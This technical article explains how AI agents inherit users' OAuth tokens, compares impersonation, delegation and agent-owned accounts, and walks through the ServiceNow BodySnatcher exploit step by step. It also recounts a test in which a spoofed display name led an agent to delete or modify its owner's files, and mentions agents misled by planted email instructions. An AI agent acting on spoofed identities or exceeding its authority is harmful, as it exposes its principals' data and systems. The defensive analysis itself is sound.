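# Inherited access tokens in AI agents and their dependence on platform authentication

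## What an AI feature inherits when it acts for a user

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions in other software, such as searching a mailbox, filing a support ticket, or changing a row in a database. Each service has to decide whether to allow the action, and services commonly treat the agent's request as though the user had made it. To be treated this way, the agent presents an access token, a short-lived digital credential that the service accepts in place of a sign-in. This can be called token inheritance, because the agent takes over the authority created when the user signed in or agreed to a connection.

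Inheriting a user's access saves a lot of work, but a well-behaved agent can still do harm if it holds the wrong person's token or if someone else has a copy of the right one. The agent's safety depends on the platform's identity layer, which signs people in, links their accounts across products, and issues, checks and cancels tokens.

### Dana's request

Dana, a sales manager, signs in to her company's systems at 8:30 on a Monday. At nine she asks the company's AI assistant to find the email in which a customer, Harlow Tools, changed its delivery date, and to put the new date in Harlow's customer record. The request involves the mail service and the customer database, but neither has any direct contact with Dana that morning.

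At 8:30 Dana typed a password and then confirmed a prompt on her phone. Establishing who someone is in this way is called authentication. Requiring two or more kinds of proof, such as something she knows and something she carries, is multi-factor authentication (MFA). The company's identity provider, which signs users in and confirms their identity to other services, ran both checks. It then opened a session by leaving a marker in her browser, which lets it recognize her for some hours without asking for the password again. Her mail, the database and the assistant all rely on this provider, so she signs in once for all of them, which is called single sign-on.

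What the assistant may do for the user is a separate matter of authorization, which means deciding what an identified party is allowed to do. The usual tool is OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application limited access to their data at a service without sharing their password. Before OAuth, according to *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), people gave applications their passwords, which the applications stored, typically in readable form. An application could then reach everything in the account, and the only way to shut it out was to change the password, which also shut out every other application that used it.

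OAuth has four roles. Dana is the resource owner, the assistant is the client, the mail service is the resource server, and the authorization server issues the tokens. At Dana's company, as at many others, the identity provider also runs the authorization server. The assistant gets its token like this:

1. The assistant sends Dana's browser to the authorization server with a list of the access it wants.
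2. The authorization server recognizes her session and shows her the list. Dana agrees. (In some companies an administrator has already agreed for everyone.)
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the assistant with a temporary code.
4. The assistant sends that code straight to the authorization server, along with its own credentials, and receives an access token.
5. The assistant presents the token to the mail service, which checks it and returns the messages.

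The extra step of exchanging a code for the token keeps the token out of the browser, where other software might pick it up. The assistant never receives the user's password.

The assistant may well reach both services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 so that a model could carry out steps it had previously listed for the user to do by hand (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). MCP began without authentication and now builds on OAuth. In the July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the AI application is the OAuth client and the "MCP server" in front of each tool is a resource server.

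### Inside the token

OAuth itself leaves the format of a token open. Many authorization servers use the JSON Web Token, a block of labeled fields with a digital signature attached, and Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, lays down a common set of fields. Decoded and slightly shortened, the token that the assistant presents to the mail service might look like this:

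```
{
  "iss": "company-identity-provider",
  "sub": "dana-4471",
  "aud": "company-mail",
  "client_id": "sales-assistant",
  "scope": "mail.read",
  "auth_time": 1794213000,
  "exp": 1794218400
}
```

Real issuers and audiences are usually web addresses, and a complete token also carries its time of issue and a serial number.

The issuer, "iss", is the server that created the token. The mail service uses that server's public key to check the signature, so a forged or edited token fails. The subject, "sub", is the person whose authority the token carries, and the mail service uses it to pick the mailbox. If the identity layer put the wrong person here, every later check can succeed and the assistant will still open the wrong mailbox.

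The audience, "aud", is the service for which the authorization server issued the token. The customer database must refuse this token, so the assistant needs a second one to update Harlow's record. The scope lists the kinds of action the token permits, which here include reading mail but not sending it. The expiry, "exp", is given in seconds since the start of 1970, and here it is 10:00 Greenwich time that Monday, an hour after issue. The optional field "auth_time" records when Dana signed in, 8:30.

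That leaves "client_id", the application that received the token. It is easy to overlook, and a mail log that keeps only the subject will show Dana reading her own mail. (A company can instead trade her token for a new one with an "actor claim", a field that identifies the assistant as acting for her.)

After checking the token's signature, issuer, audience and expiry, the mail service must still decide whether to allow the particular request. In a sound design, the assistant can do only what both the token's scope and Dana's own permissions allow. A scope that permits editing customer records does not let the assistant edit a record that Dana herself may not edit. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, also requires MCP servers to validate the token and then apply its scopes and their own local policy.

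*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a companion standard, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in the same ways as any other holder, without having to prove possession of a secret key. Dana's token is a bearer token, so a copy of it works as well as the original. The standard's sample response from an authorization server contains an access token that lasts 3,600 seconds and a refresh token, which is a normally longer-lived credential that the application uses to get new access tokens without involving the user. The application sends refresh tokens only to the authorization server, never to services such as mail. The one-hour limit on Dana's token applies to that token alone, so the assistant's access can last much longer.

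### Five links

The identity layer performs five tasks between the prompt on Dana's phone and the change to the customer record. An attacker who compromises any one of them may be able to do what Dana can do.

1. The sign-in and the matching of accounts. The identity provider has to establish that the person at the keyboard is Dana. If she reaches the assistant through some other product, such as a chat tool, the platform also has to match her chat account to her company account. An attacker who gets through either step is Dana as far as every later check can tell, which was the trouble with a flaw in the business platform ServiceNow.
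2. The consent. Dana or an administrator agrees that a particular application may have particular access. If an attacker persuades Dana to approve the attacker's own application, the real authorization server will issue it real tokens.
3. The issue and checking of tokens. The authorization server has to put the right subject, audience and scope in each token, and every service has to check them. A mail service that ignores the audience field will accept tokens meant for some other service.
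4. The storage of tokens. The assistant, or an outside company that keeps tokens for it, has to hold them where nobody can copy them.
5. The cancellation of tokens. When Dana leaves the company, loses her laptop or disconnects the assistant, her tokens have to stop working. This is harder than it sounds with tokens like the one above, since the mail service can check the signature without contacting the authorization server and may not learn that anyone has canceled it.

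An attacker who signs in as Dana gets everything she has access to on every service, while a thief with only the token shown above can read her mail until ten o'clock. Both are limited to Dana's own permissions. At least one kind of attack is not, because anyone who obtains the identity provider's signing key can create tokens for any subject, and the services will accept them.

### Why the second factor protects only the sign-in

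MFA protects accounts well at sign-in, because a thief who has Dana's password still lacks her phone. Companies often treat it as the answer to stolen accounts, but the identity provider asks for the second factor at 8:30 and then relies on the session. The other four links don't involve the phone.

Dana has already signed in with both factors when she approves the wrong application, so the second factor doesn't prevent her mistake. It doesn't protect a stored token either. A thief who copies her token can present it to the mail service, which checks the token's contents but not who sent it. The thief never has to enter a password or answer a prompt. In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from a single chatbot integration, Salesloft's Drift, to reach more than 700 organizations, according to *OWASP ASI03*, a guide from the security vendor Adversa AI.

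A stolen token can still carry a record of a strong sign-in. Bertocci's standard allows optional fields for the time, method and strength of the sign-in, and their values stay the same in every token that descends from the same approval. If the assistant uses its refresh token at four in the afternoon, the new access token has a new expiry, but "auth_time" still reads 8:30 and any record of two-factor sign-in is unchanged. These fields accurately describe how Dana signed in that morning, but they don't show who holds the token at four.

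The second factor covers only part of the first link, because it confirms Dana to the identity provider but doesn't check that a chat tool matched her to the right account. MFA does make it harder for an impostor to obtain tokens, and a service can be built to read "auth_time" and demand a new sign-in before a risky action. Adversa AI therefore goes a little too far in calling MFA irrelevant for machine tokens.

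### What inheritance gets right, and what an agent adds

Inheritance is practical because Dana's company has already decided which customer records she may see, and the assistant works within that decision from its first day. Nobody has to create an account for it or guess what permissions it needs. If Dana moves to another region, an administrator changes her access once and the assistant's access changes too, provided the services check her current permissions rather than an old copy.

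The common alternatives are often worse. Many companies run agents on a shared API key, a fixed secret string that identifies a program rather than a person. A single key for the whole sales team would have to open every record that anyone on the team might need, so the assistant could show Dana records she couldn't open herself. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites another publication's finding that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as identities in their own right, while the rest use shared API keys (45.6%) or inherited human credentials. The wording leaves the exact share of inherited credentials unclear, but separate identities for agents are still the exception.

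Applications have acted on people's tokens for well over a decade, so much of the risk is old. Hardt's example from 2012 is a printing service that fetches a user's photos. It uses one service for one purpose, and its code does the same thing each time. Dana's assistant, by contrast, called two services in response to one sentence from her, and a vaguer sentence ("get me ready for the Harlow meeting") might set off calls to six, none of which she would have specified. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, written for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, South (2025) points out that a click or a completed form clearly records what the user wanted, whereas an agent has to infer intent from free text, documents or recordings. Dana wanted one date changed in one record, but the database token may well cover every record she can edit, so limiting the change to that date depends on how the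 model interprets her sentence.

Dana could also ask the assistant to check for changed delivery dates every Friday night. It would run on refreshed tokens while she was asleep, hours or days after her last sign-in, and South notes that such tasks can outlive the access tokens they start with. If someone had stolen those tokens, the thief's requests and the assistant's might look much alike in the logs.

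In December 2025, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks, published a list for AI agents. The third entry, ASI03, covers this problem under the name "Identity & Privilege Abuse". Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, connect it to cases in which leaked credentials let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors, so the entry is good evidence that specialists worry about the problem, but weaker evidence of how often it happens.

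Companies are relying more on the sign-in. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced in June 2026 that the MCP extension of that name was stable. The extension lets a company's identity provider connect an employee to every approved MCP server through a single login, with the aim of replacing the separate consent prompt for each server (InfoQ, 2026). Atlassian, which makes workplace software, has the feature in private beta. An administrator approves a client such as Claude centrally, and employees find it already connected when they sign in. Atlassian still issues its own tokens, with their own scopes, after checking the identity provider's statement about the user. Having fewer prompts helps because people who see many of them learn to click through. But one bad sign-in, or one wrong entry on the administrator's list, can affect every connected service at once.

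## Choosing whose authority the agent carries

When Dana's assistant opened her mailbox, it used a token that named her as the subject. Her company could instead have had it replay a token that another program already held for her, carry a token that named both her and itself, or sign in with only its own account. The choice determines which permissions limit the agent and what anyone can later learn from the logs.

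Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard also known as RFC 8693, define two of the terms. An agent that impersonates Dana is indistinguishable from her, within the rights its token carries, to any service that receives the token. An agent that acts by delegation keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it represents her. (Security writers also use "impersonation" for an attacker who passes for someone else. In this section it means a permitted program using a token that shows only the user.)

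### Replaying the user's token

Suppose Dana opens the assistant from a page on her company's portal. The portal already holds a token for her, so the quickest way to build the assistant is to give it that token and let it call the customer database. The database checks the signature, finds "dana-4471" in the subject field and opens her records. The "client_id" field identifies the portal, because the authorization server issued the token to the portal, so nothing in the request shows that an AI agent is involved.

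If the assistant then changes the wrong delivery date, the log shows that Dana changed it. According to South, services often log an agent's calls the same way as the user's own. An engineer looking for a fault in the assistant can't separate its edits from hers, and an administrator who wants to switch the assistant off for an afternoon has to cut off either Dana or the whole portal. The database also can't enforce a rule such as "the assistant may not export customer lists", because it can't distinguish the assistant's requests from Dana's.

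Replay also encourages broad tokens. It works only if every service the assistant needs accepts the portal's token, so builders are tempted to use one token for mail, calendar and customer records. Anyone who copies that token can then access all three.

Impersonation can be much narrower. Jones and colleagues note that the token can limit it by scope or time, or allow only one use. If an assistant only summarizes a record that Dana already has open, the missing name matters little. The other extreme is an agent that operates a web browser in which the user has already signed in. South points out that such agents bypass the controls on a service's programming interface, and that a website can hardly tell their clicks from the user's.

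Dana's original token was somewhat better than a replayed one, because its "client_id" field did at least identify the assistant.

### Exchanging it for a token that names both

With token exchange, the assistant trades Dana's token at the authorization server for a new one, which can be narrower and can name the assistant as well. The portal now sends the assistant a token whose audience is the assistant itself, so the customer database would refuse it. The assistant then makes a request like this one, which is invented and has its long identifiers shortened:

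```
grant_type          token-exchange
subject_token       (Dana's token, with the assistant as audience)
subject_token_type  access_token
actor_token         (the assistant's own token)
actor_token_type    jwt
audience            customer-database
scope               records.read records.update
```

The subject token represents the person the assistant is acting for. The actor token represents the party that will use the new token, here the assistant. The standard requires a subject token but leaves the actor token optional. In Jones and colleagues' worked example without an actor token, the new token has a new audience and the same subject, but nothing in it identifies the client, so the exchange succeeds but results in impersonation. Even when the client sends an actor token, the authorization server's policy decides whether the new token will name both parties, so a builder should decode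 one in testing to check.

The audience and scope are only requests. The server may grant a different scope, in which case its response must state what it granted. The assistant may list several audiences, but the scopes then apply at all of them. Three scopes at four services make twelve combinations, some of them unwanted, so a separate exchange for each service is safer.

The server should also require the assistant to authenticate itself when requesting the exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that if the server skips this step, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others. Dana's token may also contain a "may_act" field naming a party allowed to act for her, and the server can refuse an exchange by anyone else.

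If the server accepts the request, the new token might decode to this:

```
{
  "iss": "company-identity-provider",
  "sub": "dana-4471",
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "scope": "records.read records.update",
  "exp": 1794215100,
  "act": { "sub": "sales-assistant" }
}
```

The subject is still Dana, so the database applies her permissions. The actor claim, "act", identifies the assistant, so the database can also apply a rule for the assistant and record both names. If the assistant passes work to another agent, the claim can hold earlier actors nested inside it. This token expires at 9:05, five minutes after issue, and one sample token in the standard lasts one minute. The server typically won't issue a refresh token with it. Issuing the new token doesn't affect the validity of Dana's original token.

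During the exchange, the authorization server has to validate the tokens it receives, but it doesn't ask Dana for her password or send a prompt to her phone. Suppose an intruder gets a chat account matched to Dana's company account and asks the assistant about Harlow Tools through the chat tool. The platform produces a genuine token with "dana-4471" as its subject, so the exchange succeeds and the database receives a token that names Dana and the assistant. The log entry reads "sales-assistant for dana-4471", which is more detailed than "dana-4471" alone but still names the wrong person. Adding token exchange to a platform with weak account matching therefore improves the records of what the agent did without improving protection against the intruder.

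### Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow

Microsoft offers an exchange of this kind, called the on-behalf-of flow, in its identity provider, Entra ID. The request has a different grant type from the one in RFC 8693 and carries the user's token in a field named "assertion", but it does the same job:

1. Dana's application calls a service in the middle, here the assistant, with a token whose audience is the assistant.
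2. The assistant sends that token to Entra ID, along with its own credentials (a secret or a certificate) and the scope it wants at the next service.
3. Entra ID checks the credentials and the token, and returns a new token for the next service.
4. The assistant calls the next service with the new token.

The assistant can exchange only a token that names it as the audience, so even if it had Dana's mail token, it couldn't exchange that for a database token. The new token carries only delegated scopes. Roles stay with the user and never pass to the application, so that Dana can't use the assistant to reach something she couldn't reach herself. The assistant has no screen for requesting consent during an exchange, so Dana has to approve the onward access when she signs in.

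Dana may be needed again if the next service's policy demands something she hasn't provided, such as a second factor. Entra ID then refuses the exchange with the error "interaction_required". The assistant is supposed to pass this error back to the application Dana is using, which can take her through the missing step. Microsoft tells developers not to retry with a cached token. Falling back on a more powerful account would be even worse, and an agent instructed to finish the task at all costs might well do that if its code permits it.

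Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes a version for AI agents. A developer registers a template called a blueprint and creates individual agent identities from it. An agent identity has no credentials of its own, so the blueprint has to obtain a token to authenticate it. Entra ID checks that Dana's token was meant for the blueprint and that the token the blueprint obtained names the agent making the exchange. Agents in this system can't open a sign-in page, so an administrator grants permissions to the blueprint. The agents made from it can inherit those permissions, so one careless grant can affect all of them.

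The resulting token identifies Dana in the "oid" field and the agent in "azp" (or "appid" in an older token format), and includes a numeric code showing that the actor is an AI agent. Microsoft recommends that services use these fields for their audit logs. The token can also identify the blueprint, which Microsoft advises services to log but not to use for access decisions, since a rule that admitted one blueprint would admit many agents.

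### What three sets of permissions leave over

In an invented example of delegation, Dana may take 12 kinds of action in a customer database, from viewing records to deleting them. On the consent screen, she approved five for the assistant: viewing records, changing delivery dates, adding notes, editing contact details and exporting lists. The administrator's policy for the assistant allows four: viewing records, changing delivery dates, adding notes and sending quotes. The assistant can do only what Dana's permissions, her consent and the policy all allow: viewing records, changing delivery dates and adding notes. It can't send quotes because Dana didn't approve that, and it can't export lists because the policy forbids it.

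*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) formalizes this idea. In its model, an agent's access is the intersection of what the delegating user can access, what that user has delegated to the agent, and what the agent's current context allows.

Dana's 12 permissions are stored in the database, her consent is recorded as the token's scope, and the administrator's policy can apply only where something identifies the agent. If the assistant replays the portal's token, the policy can't identify it and Dana never sees its consent screen, so it can use all 12 permissions. With delegation, the assistant can still use all 12 if Dana approves everything and the administrator sets no policy, and the only gain is that the log names the assistant. Ibrahim and Li likewise regard delegation without conditions as equivalent to classical impersonation.

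A token's contents are fixed once the server issues it, so Ibrahim and Li argue for checking both the delegation and the user's current permissions at each request. They provide proofs for their design, but they measured its overhead on large synthetic models, so the overhead in a working company is still unknown.

### Giving the agent an account of its own

In the third arrangement, the assistant signs in with a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, and doesn't use Dana's account. In another invented company, the assistant serves sales, support and finance, so its account has 40 rights, enough for any request from those departments. When Dana makes a request, the assistant's software adds a line to the prompt that identifies her as the current user, from sales, and instructs the model to show her only what sales may see. The model then calls the database, which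 receives a valid token for the service account.

Auth0, an identity software company, describes the same loss in ordinary applications. When a program authenticates as itself, the next service can identify only the calling application, even if a user started the request. With an AI agent, the only remaining trace of the user may be that sentence in the prompt. The database can no longer apply Dana's 12 permissions, and the model's output determines which of the 40 rights the agent uses.

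An assistant that uses a service account may give data to someone who isn't allowed to see it. Suppose a colleague types that she is standing in for the finance director this week and needs a customer's credit limit. If the model believes her, the database returns the figure, having made all its checks correctly. The assistant is then a confused deputy, a program led to use its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The database log shows the service account reading a credit limit, as it does dozens of times a day. The assistant's own log may show who asked, if anyone kept it, but someone has to match the two logs by time. The company may not notice the disclosure until a salesperson mentions a number she shouldn't know.

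A reviewer can find this weakness by tracing how the user's identity gets from the sign-in to the database call. If it passes through the prompt, the model can lose it or a user can persuade the model to disregard it. If a service supports only service accounts, ordinary code outside the model should take the user's identity from the signed-in session and check that user's permissions before making the call.

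Otsuka and colleagues report that a shared API key is the most common arrangement for agents. It has the same weakness, and because several programs use the same key, the log may not even show which of them acted. Replacing the key after a theft also interrupts all of them.

An account that belongs to a single agent avoids that problem. When an agent in Microsoft's system acts alone, its token identifies the agent as both the subject and the calling application, and lists the permissions an administrator assigned to it. Microsoft also lets an agent use a special user account of its own. The token then has the type "user", like Dana's, and only a separate numeric code shows that no human is behind the account. A service that checks only the type will treat the agent as a person.

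### When to inherit and when to separate

Inheritance suits work that a user starts and waits for. A Microsoft design note on agents estimates that an interactive agent lasts for minutes or hours, that one user may run many at once, and that each needs its identity within about ten seconds. It allows 10 to 15 minutes to set up an identity for a long-running agent, which is too long for a user waiting for an answer. Ibrahim and Li add that it isn't feasible to list every action an agent might take, so they would also reuse a company's existing access rules.

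They also want every agent to have a distinct identity. The two positions are compatible because delegation gives the agent permissions from the user while identifying it by its own name. South's paper for the OpenID Foundation likewise calls for delegation to replace impersonation. Otsuka and colleagues find in their 2026 survey that applying OAuth to agents without modification tends to push companies into either replaying the user's token or handing out broad, fixed keys, both of which destroy accountability.

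The agent's own name is only as reliable as the method used to prove it. Otsuka and colleagues consider SPIFFE the most mature method. Under this standard, a running program receives a short-lived certificate after the system checks facts such as which software image it came from. The payments company Block uses SPIFFE in production. The certificate verifies which program is running but not what the model inside it will do next, so someone can still redirect an authenticated agent by planting instructions in an email.

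The case for giving an agent its own permissions is strongest when no user is present. South gives the example of an agent that enrolls a new employee over days or weeks, ordering hardware, creating a personnel record and signing the person up for benefits. No single session lasts that long, and the work belongs to the company more than to whichever manager started it. If the agent depended on that manager's token, the job would stop when she left. South recommends giving such an agent a lasting identity and a way to ask a person to approve exceptions, such as a signing bonus above the usual limit.

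An agent's identity remains a target for as long as it exists. South warns that if someone takes over the enrollment agent, the company has to remove its identity from every system it touches, as well as cancel its current tokens. Such accounts also accumulate. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis that found 144 non-human identities for every human one in company systems, and they report an industry group's advice that each should have a named owner. Two sample tokens in Microsoft's documentation suggest how much token lifetimes can differ. The token for an agent acting alone lasts a little over eight hours, while the token from the on-behalf-of flow lasts 3,269 seconds, or just under an hour.

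Dana's Friday-night check for changed delivery dates could run under delegation or under the agent's own identity. Under delegation, the authorization server would issue a refresh token. Jones and colleagues allow this when the user is absent, and Microsoft supports it for agents working in the background. Dana's permissions would still limit the assistant, and the job would stop if her account were closed, which is appropriate for a job that reads her mailbox. But if the database required a second factor overnight, nobody would be there to supply it.

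Alternatively, customers could send such notices to a shared team mailbox. Over the weekend, an agent with its own account that can read only that mailbox could draw up a list of changes. On Monday Dana would review the list, and the assistant would use a token naming both Dana and itself to enter the dates she approved. This takes more work to build, but the agent that runs unattended can't change any records.

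### Where the standards stand

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, standardized the basic token exchange in 2020 as RFC 8693. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well. South finds existing tools adequate for an agent that works inside one company while its user waits, as in Dana's Monday request.

Beyond it, most of the work is in IETF drafts, which anyone may submit and which lapse after about six months unless renewed. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argued in April that existing standards provide no consistent way to represent the actor across token types or to classify what type of entity it is. That version expired on 1 November. Auth0 has already built the draft's new fields into its product and puts the agent in "act", while Microsoft uses "azp". A service that accepts tokens from both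 companies therefore needs separate code for each, and an investigator who searches the logs only for "act" will miss agents with Microsoft tokens.

A broader draft, AIMS, combines existing standards into an architecture for agent identity. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026, its security section still read "TODO". *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for chains of agents. It is a June draft that expires on 17 December.

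In the United States, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of the standards agency NIST, is working on guidance. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), includes basic questions such as what counts as strong authentication for an agent and whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles based partly on those responses. As Biometric Update summarizes them, an agent should have an identity distinct from the people it works for, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent that replays its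 user's token does not present a distinct identity.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet satisfy all ten. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide, but in mid-November NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still described the project as potential. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) NCCoE was collecting comments and planned to publish a draft project description later. Anyone building an agent this winter will rely on RFC 8693 and any extensions their identity provider has added.

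### Choosing among the three

| Arrangement | What the service receives | What its log can record | How it fails | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent replays the user's token (impersonation) | The user only | The user | The agent's mistakes look like the user's, and nobody can limit or stop the agent separately | The agent only reads what the user already has open, or an old service accepts nothing else |
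| The agent carries a token naming both (delegation) | The user and the agent | Both | A wrong user in the original token carries over into the new one | The agent does one person's work with that person's data |
| The agent uses its own account | The agent only | The agent, or with a shared key perhaps not even that | The agent uses its rights for someone who lacks them | The work belongs to a team or runs unattended, and a few rights are enough |

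## Confirming who is asking before the agent acts

Dana messages the sales assistant's bot in her company's chat tool, asking it to "move the Harlow delivery to the 14th". The chat provider's servers forward the message to the platform that runs the assistant. Before the platform can obtain a token, it must determine whose authority the assistant will use. If it picks the wrong person, the token exchange still succeeds and the request still passes every database check.

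The platform needs proof that the message came through an integration the company set up, and separate proof that the person typing is Dana. Checking the integration doesn't confirm who is typing, though it is easy to treat it as if it did.

Integrations usually prove themselves with a secret they share with the platform. ServiceNow, whose software many large companies use to run IT support and other internal services, offers a method of this kind as an alternative to OAuth. According to ServiceNow's *Configure Message Authentication for inbound communication* (2025), an administrator can set up either a static token or a hash token. A static token is a fixed string that works like a password, so anyone who has seen it can use it. (In the usual hash design, the sender calculates a value from the secret and the message, and the secret itself never travels.)

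Either kind shows only that the sender has the integration's secret. The integration uses the same secret for every employee who uses the chat tool, including Dana, her manager and the system administrator. Unless the platform requires something more, anyone with the secret can claim to be any of them.

### Account linking

Account linking matches a person on one platform, such as a chat tool, to an account on another. ServiceNow's *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations* (2025) describes how the company automated it. In earlier releases, the bot asked chat users to link their accounts or continue as guests. With auto-linking on, the platform looks for the chat user's email address in its own user table. If it finds a match, it treats the user as authenticated without prompting them.

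An employee can order a laptop or report a broken printer from the chat window without signing in anywhere else. A matching email address is reasonable evidence of identity when the chat tool signs people in through the company's identity provider and reports the address from its own records. But an email address alone shows only who someone claims to be, since other people can know it.

A reviewer therefore needs to know where the address comes from. The sample script in ServiceNow's documentation reads it from a lookup reply, in a field named with Microsoft's term for a sign-in name, so the person typing the message can't choose it. A script that took the address from the message would accept whatever the sender wrote. A smaller weakness of the sample is that it goes through every user record with the matching address and keeps the last one. If an employee's ordinary and administrator accounts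 share an address, the order of the records decides which permissions she gets.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set stricter rules for services that accept sign-ins from another organization. The service must require an authenticated session with an account before linking anything to it, and must notify the user when it adds a new identity. If it matches people by attributes such as an address, those attributes must single out one person. The session requirement also works well for chat messages, although they aren't the formal sign-ins NIST had in mind, because people must prove they control the account they want to reach.

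Slack's *Binding accounts across services* shows developers how to obtain that proof:

1. Dana types a command, and the app receives her Slack user ID, which Slack supplies.
2. The app finds no linked account, so it creates a random one-time value, stores it next to her Slack ID, and sends her a link containing the value in a message only she can see.
3. The link opens a page on the company's own system, where she signs in as usual, with her second factor if the company requires one.
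4. The company's system looks up the one-time value, finds the Slack ID, and stores it together with the account she has just signed in to.
5. The app confirms the link in a direct message.

The user links her account once, and later commands run without a prompt. ServiceNow's manual procedure is similar. According to ServiceNow, a user who declines to link can continue as a guest but will find only public topics.

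Slack's pattern is still vulnerable because the link works for whoever opens it. An intruder with a Slack account of his own could request a link and send it to Dana. If she opened it while signed in, the system would attach his Slack ID to her account, and the confirmation message would go to him. To prevent this, the page should show which chat account it is about to link and require her to confirm, and the company should notify the account's owner by email. The link should also expire quickly, which Slack lists as optional.

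Builders should identify an agent's owner by a fixed user ID rather than a display name. In a case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a tester changed his display name on the chat service Discord to match that of an agent's owner. The agent refused his requests in the channel where it had already flagged him as suspicious. He then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of those flags, and it accepted him as the owner and deleted or modified the owner's files. *Agents of Chaos* suggests putting the owner's unchangeable user ID in the agent's instructions as a partial remedy. Comparing the sender's ID with the owner's in ordinary code, before the message reaches the model, would be more reliable because nothing the sender writes could change the result.

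### The ServiceNow flaw

On 23 October 2025, Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, reported a flaw that let an outsider act as any user of a customer's ServiceNow installation with only that user's email address. Costello named the flaw BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420).

ServiceNow had a chatbot, Virtual Agent, before it had AI agents. The chatbot runs workflows called topics, which developers write in advance for tasks such as resetting a password, and it can do only what a topic allows. Slack, Microsoft Teams and other outside tools connect to it through one programming interface. Each integration has a record, called a provider, that specifies how ServiceNow authenticates the integration and matches its users to ServiceNow accounts. When ServiceNow added AI agents, it supplied new providers so that agents from other companies could communicate with its own.

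ServiceNow shipped those new providers to every customer with the same fixed secret, so anyone who learned it from one installation could use it on all the others where the providers were active. The secret alone gave little access, because the chatbot still treated its holder as an unauthenticated outsider. But the providers also linked accounts automatically, using an email address that the sender supplied, and asked for no second factor. If an outsider had the secret and supplied an administrator's address, the chatbot treated them as that administrator for the rest of the conversation.

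An attacker without a ServiceNow account could still start AI agents through the older chatbot interface. ServiceNow's official interface for outside agents requires an account, but Costello read its code and found that it only converts each request into the chatbot's format and puts it in the chatbot's queue, where an internal topic starts the agent. A message through the older interface could call the same topic. Any agent marked active would run if the user had the necessary permissions, although customers had generally understood that an agent could run outside testing only after someone deployed it to a suitable channel.

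One such agent came with the AI application as an example, and its internal identifier was the same at every customer. It could create records in any table. On ServiceNow, user accounts are records in a table, and so are the assignments of roles to users. The attack in Costello's demonstration ran as follows:

1. He presented the shared secret and gave an administrator's email address.
2. He asked the example agent to create a user account and then give it the administrator role.
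3. The agent prepared the account and asked for confirmation. He sent a second message telling it to proceed.
4. The agent prepared the role assignment and asked again, and he sent the same approval.
5. He used the ordinary "forgot password" page to set a password for the new account, which had an email address he controlled, and signed in as an administrator.

He did the first four steps without seeing the agent's replies, which went to an address fixed in the provider's settings. He therefore couldn't see the new account's identifier, which he needed to assign the role. Asking the agent to create the account and assign the role in one instruction worked, because the agent had the identifier of the account it had just created.

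The confirmation step failed for a related reason. ServiceNow had set the record-creating tool to run under supervision, so the agent asked for approval before each change. Costello never saw the question, but he waited eight to ten seconds for the agent to reach it and then sent his approval. The platform accepted the approval because it arrived in the same conversation, under the same claimed identity. This confirmation can catch an agent that has misunderstood its user, but here the impostor was answering for the user. A prompt on the real administrator's phone would have reached someone who knew nothing about the new account.

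ServiceNow acknowledged the report the same day and fixed the flaw on 30 October, when it updated most of the installations it hosts. It replaced the providers' secrets and removed the example agent. Customers who run the software themselves need to update to at least version 5.1.18 or 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents and 3.15.2 or 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API. The public record followed on 12 January 2026, and Costello published his account that week. Until then, the company's short advisory had been available only on its customer portal. According to The Stack, a technology news site, ServiceNow told Costello that the long gap between the fix and publication gave self-hosted customers time to update.

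The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) lists two critical severity scores for the flaw. ServiceNow rated it 9.3 out of 10 under the current version of the standard scoring system, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 9.8 under an older version.

ServiceNow said in January that it was unaware of anyone exploiting the flaw against its customers (Willing, 2026, *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents*). The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation that month. Neither statement rules out an undetected attack, since Costello told the news site TechInformed that conversation logs don't show whether someone spoofed the user who started a conversation. He suggested comparing the network address in the transaction logs with the administrator's usual one and looking for new accounts with outside email addresses, and a customer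 who had done neither would have had little to report.

The flaw still matters for anyone who hasn't updated. In early November 2026, its GCVE entry listed a score of 53% from EPSS, a statistical model that estimates the chance of exploitation within the next 30 days. The score doesn't mean that an attack has happened, but it puts the flaw in the top 2% of those the model covers.

### How much of the severity came from AI

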